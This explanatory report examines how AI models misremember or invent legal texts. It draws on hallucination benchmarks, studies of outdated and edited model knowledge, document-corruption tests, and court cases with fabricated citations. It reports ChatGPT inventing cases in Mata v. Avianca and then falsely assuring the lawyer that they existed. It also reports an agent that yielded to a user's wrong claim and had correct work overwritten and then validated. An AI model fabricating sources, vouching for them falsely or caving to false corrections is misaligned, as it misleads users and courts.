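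The results on the revised questions come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its summary lists only the top three models on each measure, so some of the figures here are inferred. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, has a net score of 46, so it gives about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 69% of the questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top three for net score, so its net score is at most 46. It gives wrong answers to 4% of the questions it does not get right, so its accuracy is at most about 48%.

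The lowest rate among these models fell from 26% to 4%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the questions changed in between. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% in September, and better questions may account for some of the drop since then. When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as an error, and such cases would make up a larger share of the errors for a model that makes few.

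The results on the original questions alone show a large improvement. In ten months, the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 63% or more. Gemini 4 Argon got three times as many questions right as Claude 4.5 Haiku and made about a third as many errors. Developers could have trained their models on the 600 published questions, but these were only a tenth of the test.

Knowledge and caution have not improved together, however. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article on the company's tests from early 2026, reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Argon was slightly less accurate on the original questions but made about a fifth as many errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier table of results on the original questions, ranks MiniCPM5-1B,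 a very small model, first with a hallucination rate of 1%. A model can achieve a low rate by answering hardly anything, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

### Familiar names and missing details

Experiments on the internal workings of models help explain why a model can know a lot and still guess. The signals for familiar and unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 were already present in the base model, before chat training, and also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training taught the model to use an existing ability to recognise unfamiliar names when deciding whether to answer. If newer models work in a similar way, a developer could change how often a model abstains without adding much to what it knows, which would fit the difference between the two Gemini models.

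The signal reflects familiarity with the name, though, and a user usually wants something more specific. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous image recognition paper by other people. They think Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default refusal, so the model produced a plausible title for a researcher in that field.

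A request for a case citation can go wrong in the same way. The name of a frequently sued company or a busy court will be familiar to the model from thousands of documents, but that is no evidence that the model has stored the volume and page of a particular decision. A completely obscure name may be safer, because the model is more likely to keep to its default of refusing to answer.

This remains a hypothesis for legal records, because the experiments used small models from 2024 and questions about people, places, films and similar subjects. The experiments also don't explain how Google reduced Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate. A model could learn to use other signals of uncertainty, such as whether it has recalled the specific detail, and a model that reasons before answering can compare several possible answers and abstain if they differ.

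### Why short answers say little about exact wording

AA-Omniscience requires a model to decide once per question whether to answer or abstain, but reciting a legal provision requires many such decisions. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 recited Article 20 of China's Patent Law, it got the rule right but changed one phrase. Declining the whole request would have withheld a mostly correct text, so the useful response would have been to recite the article and mark that phrase as uncertain. A model that is good at declining whole questions might still be unable to identify which phrases are uncertain.

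Small error rates also add up over a longer text. As a rough illustration, suppose a provision contains ten arbitrary details, such as deadlines, amounts and references to other sections, and the model gets each one wrong 4% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the provision is

$$1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%$$

At a 22% error rate per detail, the chance of at least one mistake is about 92%. Real provisions will differ, because the questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard and a model that has stored one detail of a provision has probably stored others. But even a model that almost never gives a wrong short answer could often make a mistake in a full section.

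The grading is also looser than a comparison with an official text. Under the original instructions, a misspelt personal name is acceptable if it clearly refers to the right person, and one example accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. Section and version numbers have to match exactly, which is the right standard for a legal reference. The grading does not check punctuation, the choice between "may" and "shall", or word order.

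The questions also do not test whether a model can recognise that a section or case is invented, because the question writers made sure that each one had a single correct answer. Someone who asks for section 3E.15 of the Minnesota Statutes needs the model to recognise that it does not exist. The overall scores also do not show how well a model does in law. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law while Grok 4 led in health, and Artificial Analysis shows the results for each field mainly as a comparison between models. All the original questions are in English and many of the sources are from English-speaking countries, so the overall scores are weaker evidence for German or Chinese law.

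### What frequent abstention costs

On the original questions, a user who switched from Gemini 4 Argon to GPT-6 Astra would get 13 more correct answers per 100 and about 11 more wrong ones. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It probably is for a quiz, but in a court filing one false citation can do more harm than several correct ones do good.

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, which is too lenient for authoritative records. With the 9-point penalty from Kalai and colleagues' example, Gemini 4 Carbon would still score above zero on the revised questions, but Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −130, despite being the most accurate model. This is a little unfair to Claude Fable 5.1, which might have declined more questions if the instructions had mentioned such a penalty.

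The share of definite answers that are correct may be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. Excluding partially correct answers, that share is about 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 76% for Claude Fable 5.1. Neither figure is high enough to use an answer without checking it, and the user cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is wrong.

Models also sometimes decline questions they could answer. AA-Omniscience doesn't require models to answer, so the results don't show how many of the declined questions a model would have got right. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than its predecessor Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, which could mean that it had stored fewer facts or that it declined questions it could have answered correctly. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had encoded many facts they could not recall directly, so a user who gets a refusal may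 still get the right answer by rephrasing the question. But pressing a cautious model for an answer may instead produce a guess.

An abstention does little harm to a lawyer with access to an official database, since the lawyer should look up the text anyway. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems with search tools, where an abstention can prompt a search. An abstention does much more harm to a user with no other source. A model's gaps are probably mostly in obscure provisions that rarely appear in the training text, so a cautious model may answer questions about famous law but decline the ones where the user most needs help.

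## Experiments on outdated and altered text

A model that declines questions it cannot answer may still recite, word for word, the old text of a provision that the legislature has since amended. Researchers have tested for this problem and for errors caused by changes to the model or by repeated rewriting, but mostly with short facts or working documents and rarely with statutes.

### Old and new facts in the same weights

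Training text spans many years, so a model may be trained on both the old and the new version of a law and still give the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) call this *parametric temporal conflict* in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They tested for it in four open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 8,746 changes of office holder from Wikidata, dated 2010 to 2024. The offices were heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches.

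Let $q$ be a plain question, such as who heads a certain company, and let $c$ be a date added to it. A model has a conflict if

$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q) \quad\text{and}\quad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the former and the newer office holder. The researchers also required the model to give the newer name a probability of at least about 5% per token, on average, when the question included a date. This removed facts that the model had probably never stored.

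Without a date, every model ranked the former holder above the newer one in 53% to 54% of all records. Few of these cases were conflicts, in which the newer name was probable enough with a date and the date clearly reversed the ranking. Among the records that passed the filter, the conflict rate rose from 4.1% in the smallest model to 10.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. Conflicts made up about 2% of all outdated preferences in the smallest model and 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most outdated answers in this test therefore look more like missing or weak knowledge than a wrong choice between two stored facts.

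The table shows how often different interventions moved the newer name ahead in the conflict cases.

| Model | Conflicts | Date added | Told to give the current fact | Activity copied from dated question | Learned pattern added | Random pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 101 | 61% | 42% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 248 | 78% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 481 | 79% | 15% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
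| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 81% | 19% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

Adding a date to the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of conflicts. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had selected these cases with a similar dated question. Telling a model to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked much less often than naming a date, so someone who wants the law in force today should probably write out today's date.

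The last three columns come from experiments inside the network. The researchers first ran a model on the dated question, copied its internal activity at one layer, and inserted it into a run on the plain question. At the most effective layer, this flipped the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. They then added the average change in activity that a date produces instead. This fixed pattern worked much better than a random pattern of the same size in the Qwen models, but only slightly better in Mistral. These results support the view that the newer fact was already in the weights.

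These experiments do not give a chatbot a way to warn its users of conflicts. A detector trained on the models' internal activity could hardly tell conflicts from other questions, scoring between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A list of known conflicts would not transfer well between models either, since 1,287 records caused a conflict in at least one model but only six did so in all four. The recovery figures also compare the probabilities of two names supplied in advance. When the models wrote freely, they often produced no name, and no intervention consistently made them produce the newer one.

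Conflicts may be harder to resolve in statutes than in lists of office holders, because two versions of a provision often share nearly all their words. Suppose a legislature extends a deadline for appeals from 14 days to 30. The words before the number are the same in both versions, so the model has to predict the number from identical text, after training on ten years of copies with "14" and one year of copies with "30". Hossain and colleagues suggest that models may favor older facts because those facts appear more often in training data, but they tested this only indirectly. The superseded Chinese provisions that DeepSeek-R1 recited in the CLAW test could come from conflicts of this kind or from a failure to learn the current provisions at all.

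### What an updated statute requires

If a model lacks a new law, a developer can try to write it into the weights. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this for Chinese law. Annotators from law schools invented amendments to the Criminal Law and the Civil Code, changing a penalty, an element of an offence or the conduct that a provision covers. Because the amendments are fictional, they cannot have been in any model's training data.

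An updated model has to recite the new text, name the article when given its text, say which details changed, and decide invented cases whose answers depend on the amendment. Its knowledge of unamended provisions should stay the same. The researchers also compare updating one chapter with updating all the chapters at once, and check whether early updates survive later ones.

These demands are much heavier than those in most research on updating models. In CounterFact, a standard set of facts for testing updates, the new answer averages fewer than 7 English characters, while an article of the Chinese Criminal Law averages about 136 Chinese characters. The old text also remains useful after an amendment, because a court may have to apply the earlier law, depending on when the conduct took place and which version is harsher. An update that erased the old text would therefore create a new error.

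Wang and colleagues tested methods that change a model's weights and methods that put the new law in its context. Performance varied from task to task, and they concluded that existing methods fell well short of what legal work requires. The models and methods date from 2024, but the test is still a good description of what "updating the law" in a model would have to mean.

### Further training and editing

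The most direct way to update a model is to train it further on newer legal text. This adjusts all the weights, including those that support unrelated abilities, and can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the model loses things it had already learned. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by leaving the original model unchanged and training a second, smaller model as a memory for one field.

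To build the legal memory, they first ran a search over a corpus of legal training examples. For each position in the corpus, a program found the most similar passages and recorded which tokens came next in them. The memory then learned to predict this mixture of tokens, as well as the actual next token, without doing any search itself. When a user asks a question, the two models run side by side and the software combines their probabilities:

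$$p_{\text{final}}(y) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{base}}(y) + \alpha\,p_{\text{memory}}(y)$$

Here $y$ is a possible next token, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the memory gets.

Adding a legal memory with 1.7 billion parameters raised Qwen3-14B's average score by 8.97 points on LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks. A developer could in principle replace the memory after each legislative session without changing the main model. But the average can rise while the score on one task falls, and it doesn't measure whether the model reproduces exact wording. Learning from similar passages may even make exact recall worse. If ten penalty clauses have nearly the same wording but different fines, a prediction that mixes them spreads its probability over several amounts.

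The combination formula can also make the system output the old law. In the deadline example, suppose the original model gives "14" a probability of 90% and "30" a probability of 5%, while an updated memory gives the reverse. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the combined probabilities are 64.5% for "14" and 30.5% for "30", so the superseded deadline still ranks first. The new one ranks first only if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. Wei and colleagues tune $\alpha$ on a sample of the task where one is available and then keep it fixed, so the software does not raise it for provisions that have changed.

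*Knowledge editing* is more selective. It locates the weights that seem to matter most for one fact and alters them so that the model gives a different answer. This can work for a limited number of facts, but damage to the model accumulates. *BetaEdit* (2026), which proposes a method for long runs of edits, tested several earlier methods on two collections of short facts. Methods that had worked on a shorter run scored zero after 5,000 successive edits, on both the new facts and unrelated facts that should have stayed the same. Five thousand provisions would be less than 5% of German federal law, and each would be far longer than the facts in this test.

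### Changes between releases

Developers usually replace a model instead of editing it. A replacement trained on newer text may reproduce amendments that its predecessor missed, but it can also lose records that the old model had right. The set of outdated facts can also differ between models. Hossain and colleagues tested two Qwen models that share their design and training data but differ in size, and only 38 of the smaller model's 101 conflicts also occurred in the larger one.

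How models handle a supplied document also changes from one release to the next. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long series of editing tasks and scored how much of the original content survived, out of 100. Scores rose overall, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5 scored 48.3, slightly below the 49.5 of its predecessor GPT-4.1, despite being ahead after the first two tasks. An organisation that tested GPT-4.1 on its own documents could not have assumed that GPT-5 would handle them the same way.

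### Testing edits by reversing them

Researchers designed the DELEGATE-52 test to measure damage to documents from repeated rewriting. It covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy, music notation and programming. In each field, the researchers collected real documents, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and wrote five to ten editing tasks for each one.

Checking such edits normally requires an expert to prepare the correct result for every task, which would be very expensive across 52 fields. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing each edit with its inverse. In one example, a model receives the accounts of a charity and has to split them into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, without seeing the original, it gets those files and has to merge them back into one file in date order. If $M$ is the model, $s$ the original document, and $x^{\rightarrow}$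 and $x^{\leftarrow}$ the two instructions, the document that comes back is

$$\hat{s} = M\big(M(s;\,x^{\rightarrow});\,x^{\leftarrow}\big)$$

A perfect model would return $\hat{s}$ with the same content as $s$, so the researchers could check the result against the original without writing a reference version of the split files. Because each pair of edits should restore the original, they could also run ten pairs in a row (20 interactions) and compare the document with the original after each pair.

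A model could score well by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. It judged that the models had carried out the instruction fully or partly in 93.8% of the steps, and only partly in 16.7%. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too generous. The design also cannot show which edit in a pair introduced an error, and it excludes irreversible edits, such as summarising.

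For each field, the researchers wrote a program that splits a document into its parts and compares their content. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. General similarity measures were poor substitutes for these programs. On documents whose length had stayed about the same, the correlation with the programs' scores was only about 0.4 for ROUGE-L and 0.47 for similarity ratings from GPT-5.4. The problem with the missing "not" in the invented provision therefore also arises with real documents.

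### How much content repeated editing damages

The table gives scores for six of the 19 models. The last column shows the share of runs in which a single pair of edits lowered the document's score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
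| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions, and all 19 lost about half on average. In individual runs, a document typically came through several edits almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These large failures account for roughly 80% or more of the damage. Finding no errors in the first two or three edits therefore gives little assurance about the next one.

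The best models' errors are also harder to notice, because most of the loss comes from entries that are still there but have changed. Weaker models mostly delete content, which a user can detect by counting the entries.

Results depended heavily on the type of document. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python programs essentially without loss, but models did worse on ordinary prose and on specialised formats such as music notation. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met this standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Edits that reorganised a whole document, by splitting it or sorting its contents into categories, caused more damage than local changes.

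Scores also fell as documents got longer. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. In the main test, the models also received irrelevant files on the same topic. Removing these raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Letting it use tools to read files, write them and run code lowered the score to 68.3. When the researchers extended the series to 100 interactions, the damage kept accumulating, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60.

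### Limits of the test and later evidence

The paper attracted enough attention that Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long tasks with little human checking, and gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%. This range matches the scores of the top five models in the paper, while the 25% figure is the average for the top three. The clarification puts the average loss for Python at under 1%. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks, specialised tools and human review, and that the experiment's simple tools do not represent such systems.

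These qualifications are fair, since few people would have a model reorganise the same accounts 20 times without looking at them. The scores also come from models available by March 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. GPT-5.4 scored almost five times as high as GPT-4o, which is 16 months older, so the 25% figure may well be too high for the best models of late 2026. But the clarification includes no measurements of how much the extra checks help, and the finding that errors are rare, large and easy to miss does not depend on the exact average.

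Checking a figure helps only if the check uses the right source. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what newer AI agents do when a user wrongly claims that the agents' work contains an error. In one task, a user pastes in a line suggesting that an approved exchange rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The governing records give 0.92 as the approved rate for the period, and only an external feed could show a later change. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the claim anyway and had a second agent edit the file. That agent replaced the correct figure and then validated the new one. Grok 4.5 also accepted the claim, but its run ended before the file changed. Across the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol admitted to a supposed mistake and damaged correct work in about 35% of runs.

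Translation can alter a text in a similar way. In *Distinguishing lexical deviation from semantic resilience in LLM-based round-trip translation*, Kopanov had language models translate texts into another language and back. Many of the words survived even where the meaning had changed. With repeated translation, some texts kept drifting while others settled on a fixed wording, but a stable wording may still be wrong. An automatic measure of translation quality penalised harmless rewording too heavily and critical substitutions in legal text too lightly. News and creative writing, however, were the most vulnerable to damage overall.

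### Which remedy addresses which kind of drift

A remedy for one kind of drift can be useless against another or even cause it. For example, keeping the same model after a new release protects against unexpected changes in its answers, but its knowledge of the law will get older.

| Remedy | The law changed | The developer changed the model | A model rewrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a date in the question | Helps if the weights hold the new version | No | No |
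| Further training or editing | Can add new law, with a risk to the rest | Causes this kind of drift | No |
| Keeping the same model | No | Yes | No |
| Supplying the current official text | Yes | Reduces reliance on the weights | Only if each edit starts from that text |
| Comparing the output with the official text | Yes, if the comparison uses the current version | Yes | Yes |

Supplying the official text meets the most common need, because a database can be updated without retraining the model, though the model's memory may still override the text it is given. It does not protect a document that is edited repeatedly, with each edit starting from the previous output. For such documents, the official text should stay in a file that the model cannot alter, and each new version should start from that file.

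The message digest from the Minnesota system would detect any change to that file. It is less useful for a deliberately edited version, whose digest would differ even if every edit were correct. In that case, a program has to compare the original, word for word, with the parts nobody meant to change, and a person has to review the rest.

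## Court filings with invented authorities

Court decisions document invented authorities that people relied on in real disputes, which tests cannot do. By late November 2026, the best-known list of such decisions had 2,334 entries. These decisions prove that invented authorities regularly reach courts and sometimes appear in a court's own orders. They are much weaker evidence of how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many errors go unnoticed.

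### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, hoped to show that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this limit. Judge Castel described what followed in his June 22, 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca*.

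Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases through its research service, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". ChatGPT had no web search at the time, so it answered from parametric memory. He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It described the law in general terms and agreed with the argument, but cited no cases. He then asked for case law "in support" and for specific holdings in federal cases, and later typed "show me more cases". As Castel put it, the chatbot "complied by making them up". He worded each request for cases as if supporting cases existed, which may have made ChatGPT more likely to invent them.

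The best-known invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly decided by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. It names three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. Its docket number belongs to another case, and its citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of the appeals court in Washington, D.C. The text begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion.

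The fake opinion also cites other cases, and two of these citations have the right name and volume number but the wrong reporter series and page. The Supreme Court's decision in *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is at 516 U.S. 217, but ChatGPT gave 516 F.3d 1237. *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, but ChatGPT gave 330 B.R. 466. Both volume numbers are unlikely to match by chance, so the model had probably stored part of each record and filled in the rest. Other citations in the opinion were correct, but the cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point.

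Mata's lawyers filed their brief on March 1, 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases it cited. The judge could not find several of them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies. Schwartz had already failed to find the full *Varghese* opinion, but he supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main US legal databases. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were real too. These answers were no more reliable than the original citations, because they came from the same weights. Schwartz first suggested that ChatGPT had misled him, but later told the court that he already suspected the case was fake when he asked.

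Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on Schwartz, the firm, and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who had signed the brief without reading any of the cases. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. He found bad faith mainly because the lawyers stood by the cases after others had questioned them, and because they made misleading statements to the court.

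### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting similar decisions in April 2025. He had found little data on the problem and wanted to know whether it was real, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information from decisions.

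The rules on Charlotin's website limit the database to decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference and in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use is only alleged. Each entry records the court, the date, who used AI, the tool if known, the type of error and the outcome. The outcome is often just a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

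The total of 2,334 comes from Robert's article of November 23, 2026. The best source for a breakdown is Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that counted the 2,184 entries in the downloadable file on October 12.

| Group | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,492 | 68% of all entries |
| Other countries | 692 | 32% of all entries |
| US, self-represented litigants | 885 | 59% of US entries |
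| US, lawyers | 587 | 39% of US entries |
| US, others, such as experts and judges | about 20 | 1% of US entries |

Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court documents are easier to obtain there. The American share is therefore weak evidence about American lawyers.

Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a separate British collection, has a similar share of people without lawyers. Of its 100 entries, 64% concern litigants in person, a category that includes lawyers representing themselves, and 18% concern lawyers acting for others. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed incidents and warns that the shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many people in each group use AI.

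People without lawyers may also find it harder to check what a chatbot gives them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that their share of these incidents has risen every year. It contrasts the United States with Canada, where one court remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free public database with no single American equivalent.

The table below counts the types of error listed in the 50 most recent entries on Charlotin's site at two points in 2026. An entry can list several types, so the columns add up to more than 50.

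| Type of error | Decisions of January 13–26 | Decisions of April 22–May 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case or other material | 47 | 42 |
| False quotation | 11 | 12 |
| Misstated holding or other source | 16 | 15 |
| Case since overturned | 2 | 0 |

Invented material appears in 89 of the 100 entries. The overturned cases are a form of drift, since the authorities existed but were no longer good law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as observing in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. A difference of five entries in the tally is too small to confirm or contradict such a shift. The tally probably undercounts the subtler errors, because one search can reveal that a case is missing, but someone has to read the decision to find a misstated holding.

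The database also contains errors. Stanford CIS (2025) used it to study US lawyers and cut 117 entries to 114, because one was a duplicate and two involved self-represented litigants. The January entries include *Future Field Solutions v. Nordstrand* and *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, from the same Maryland court on the same day, which appear to be one case with the name spelled two ways. In a Kansas entry, the court had not established that the brief contained anything invented, and Charlotin relied on his own citation-checking software. These errors hardly affect the total, but they can mislead anyone who cites a single entry without reading the decision.

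### The publishers' counts

Westlaw and Lexis mark decisions that discuss suspected AI citations, which provides a rough check on Charlotin's total. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared the three sources in early June 2026.

| Source | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, US entries | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
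| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are within about 10% of each other, even though the lists have different purposes and criteria. They differ mostly on state courts, where Westlaw has fewer than half as many cases as Charlotin. The publishers may carry fewer state trial court orders, or their editors may apply the warning more narrowly. The Lexis figure also counts only cases with an older version of the Lexis warning, because users could not yet search for the new one. Adding the three totals would count many decisions two or three times.

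The agreement suggests that Charlotin has not greatly overcounted the federal decisions on the subject. But all three lists miss any error that a court didn't notice and write about.

### What the counts cannot show

The number of decisions in a given period depends on several things at once. As a simplification,

$$N = F \times u \times h \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of entries, $F$ is the number of filings, $u$ is the share that people prepared with AI, $h$ is the share of those that still contain an AI error when filed, and $d$ is the share of those that end up in the database. The database supplies only $N$. If twice as many people used AI and the share of filings with errors halved, $N$ would not change. Even $h$ is not a measure of model quality, because a careful user can remove an invented case before filing.

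*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares more than 955 documented US incidents with about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023. That gives about one incident per 41,000 cases. Documented incidents are therefore rare across all cases, but the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI. To take an invented figure, if people had used AI in one case in 20, the rate among those cases would be 20 times as high, or about one in 2,000. Clio also notes that the real number of incidents is almost certainly higher, because some false citations escape notice.

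An error reaches the database only if the opposing side or the court notices it, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. Parties may settle before anyone checks a brief, and a judge who finds a false citation may ignore it. The librarian who compared the databases remarks that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". Charlotin told NPR in July 2025, when he had 206 cases, that he suspected there were many more (MPR News, 2025).

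The later growth is hard to interpret for the same reason. The total had reached 712 decisions by the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). More people were using AI by then, but judges and opposing lawyers had also learned to look for invented cases, and readers had begun sending examples to Charlotin.

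The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not consider the total large, "all things considered". His explanation is plausible, since some models of late 2026 guess much less often on AA-Omniscience.

However, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 is older than the leading models of 2026, so this result does not rule out a recent improvement.

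The counts for the most recent quarters are also likely to grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total rose by 150 between October 12 and Robert's article, but the article gives only 117 cases for the whole fourth quarter. If both figures are equally up to date, at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before that quarter. Decisions also lag filings, by nearly four months in *Mata*, so a fall in decisions this autumn may reflect filings from the spring or summer. Judges might also be writing less about a problem that no longer surprises them, or lawyers might be checking more, particularly as courts adopt verification rules.

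The biggest gap in these records as evidence of what models can recall is that most entries don't name the tool. Vaquill found that 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" and 145 list it as "Unidentified". Only 117 name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, while roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers, some of which search legal databases. ChatGPT's lead may only mean that more people use it. The name "ChatGPT" also doesn't show which model was used or whether it searched the web before answering.

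An invented case in a filing is therefore not necessarily a failure of parametric memory. In November 2026, a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) described a senior Crown prosecutor in England who had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search. *Mata* is unusually clear evidence about parametric memory because the order reproduces the prompts and ChatGPT had no search function at the time. Most entries include neither the prompts nor whether the tool could search.

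### The fake opinion in the legal databases

Castel attached the fake appeals court opinion, *Varghese*, to the order as an appendix, with a watermarked instruction not to cite it. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both included the full text of the fake opinion when they added the order to their collections, and turned its citations into live links. For a short time, lawyers could read the fake opinion on the same services they use to check whether a case is real.

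Within a few days, both publishers replaced the text of the fake opinion with an image and added disclaimers. Readers could still see what ChatGPT had produced, but could no longer find it by searching for its words or follow its citations. By June 2026, both routinely put a warning at the top of such decisions. They left the invented citations in place, because these are part of the court's decision, but did not link them.

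The last step is hard because an invented citation often has the volume and page of a real case, so software that adds links automatically may connect the false name to that unrelated decision. Both publishers have occasionally made this mistake. Lexis was introducing a new warning symbol and planned to label each suspected citation with the kind of error, such as an invented case name attached to a real citation or an invented quotation from a real case.

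These measures seem to have worked for *Varghese*. In three years, only one other court cited it, and that court was describing the danger of invented cases. Other courts have cited *Mata* more than 260 times by either publisher's count.

But the publishers control only their own copies. The order is public, so a developer could include it in a new model's training text. Extracting the text from a PDF may remove the watermark, and splitting the document may separate the appendix from the judge's explanation. The model would then train on a fake opinion worded like a real one. No one has shown that this happened with *Varghese*, but repeated copies could make an invented authority easier for later models to recall in this way.

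According to Westlaw's standard warning, the suspect citations probably came from AI tools used by "a party or counsel" and are "not attributable to the Court". This is right for a decision such as *Mata* but would be wrong for an order in which the judge relied on the invented cases.

### Court orders that relied on invented cases

In the United States, lawyers often draft a proposed order for the judge to sign. This saves time, but an unchecked citation in the draft can end up in an official decision. *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026) describes an example from Georgia. Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other offences, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, filed a brief that cited nonexistent cases and largely prepared the trial court's order denying the request.

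The order included nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. According to *Payne v. State*, Leslie admitted that she used AI to draft the briefs and the proposed order and did not check the citations it generated. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that when Payne appealed, she also cited cases that did not match her argument.

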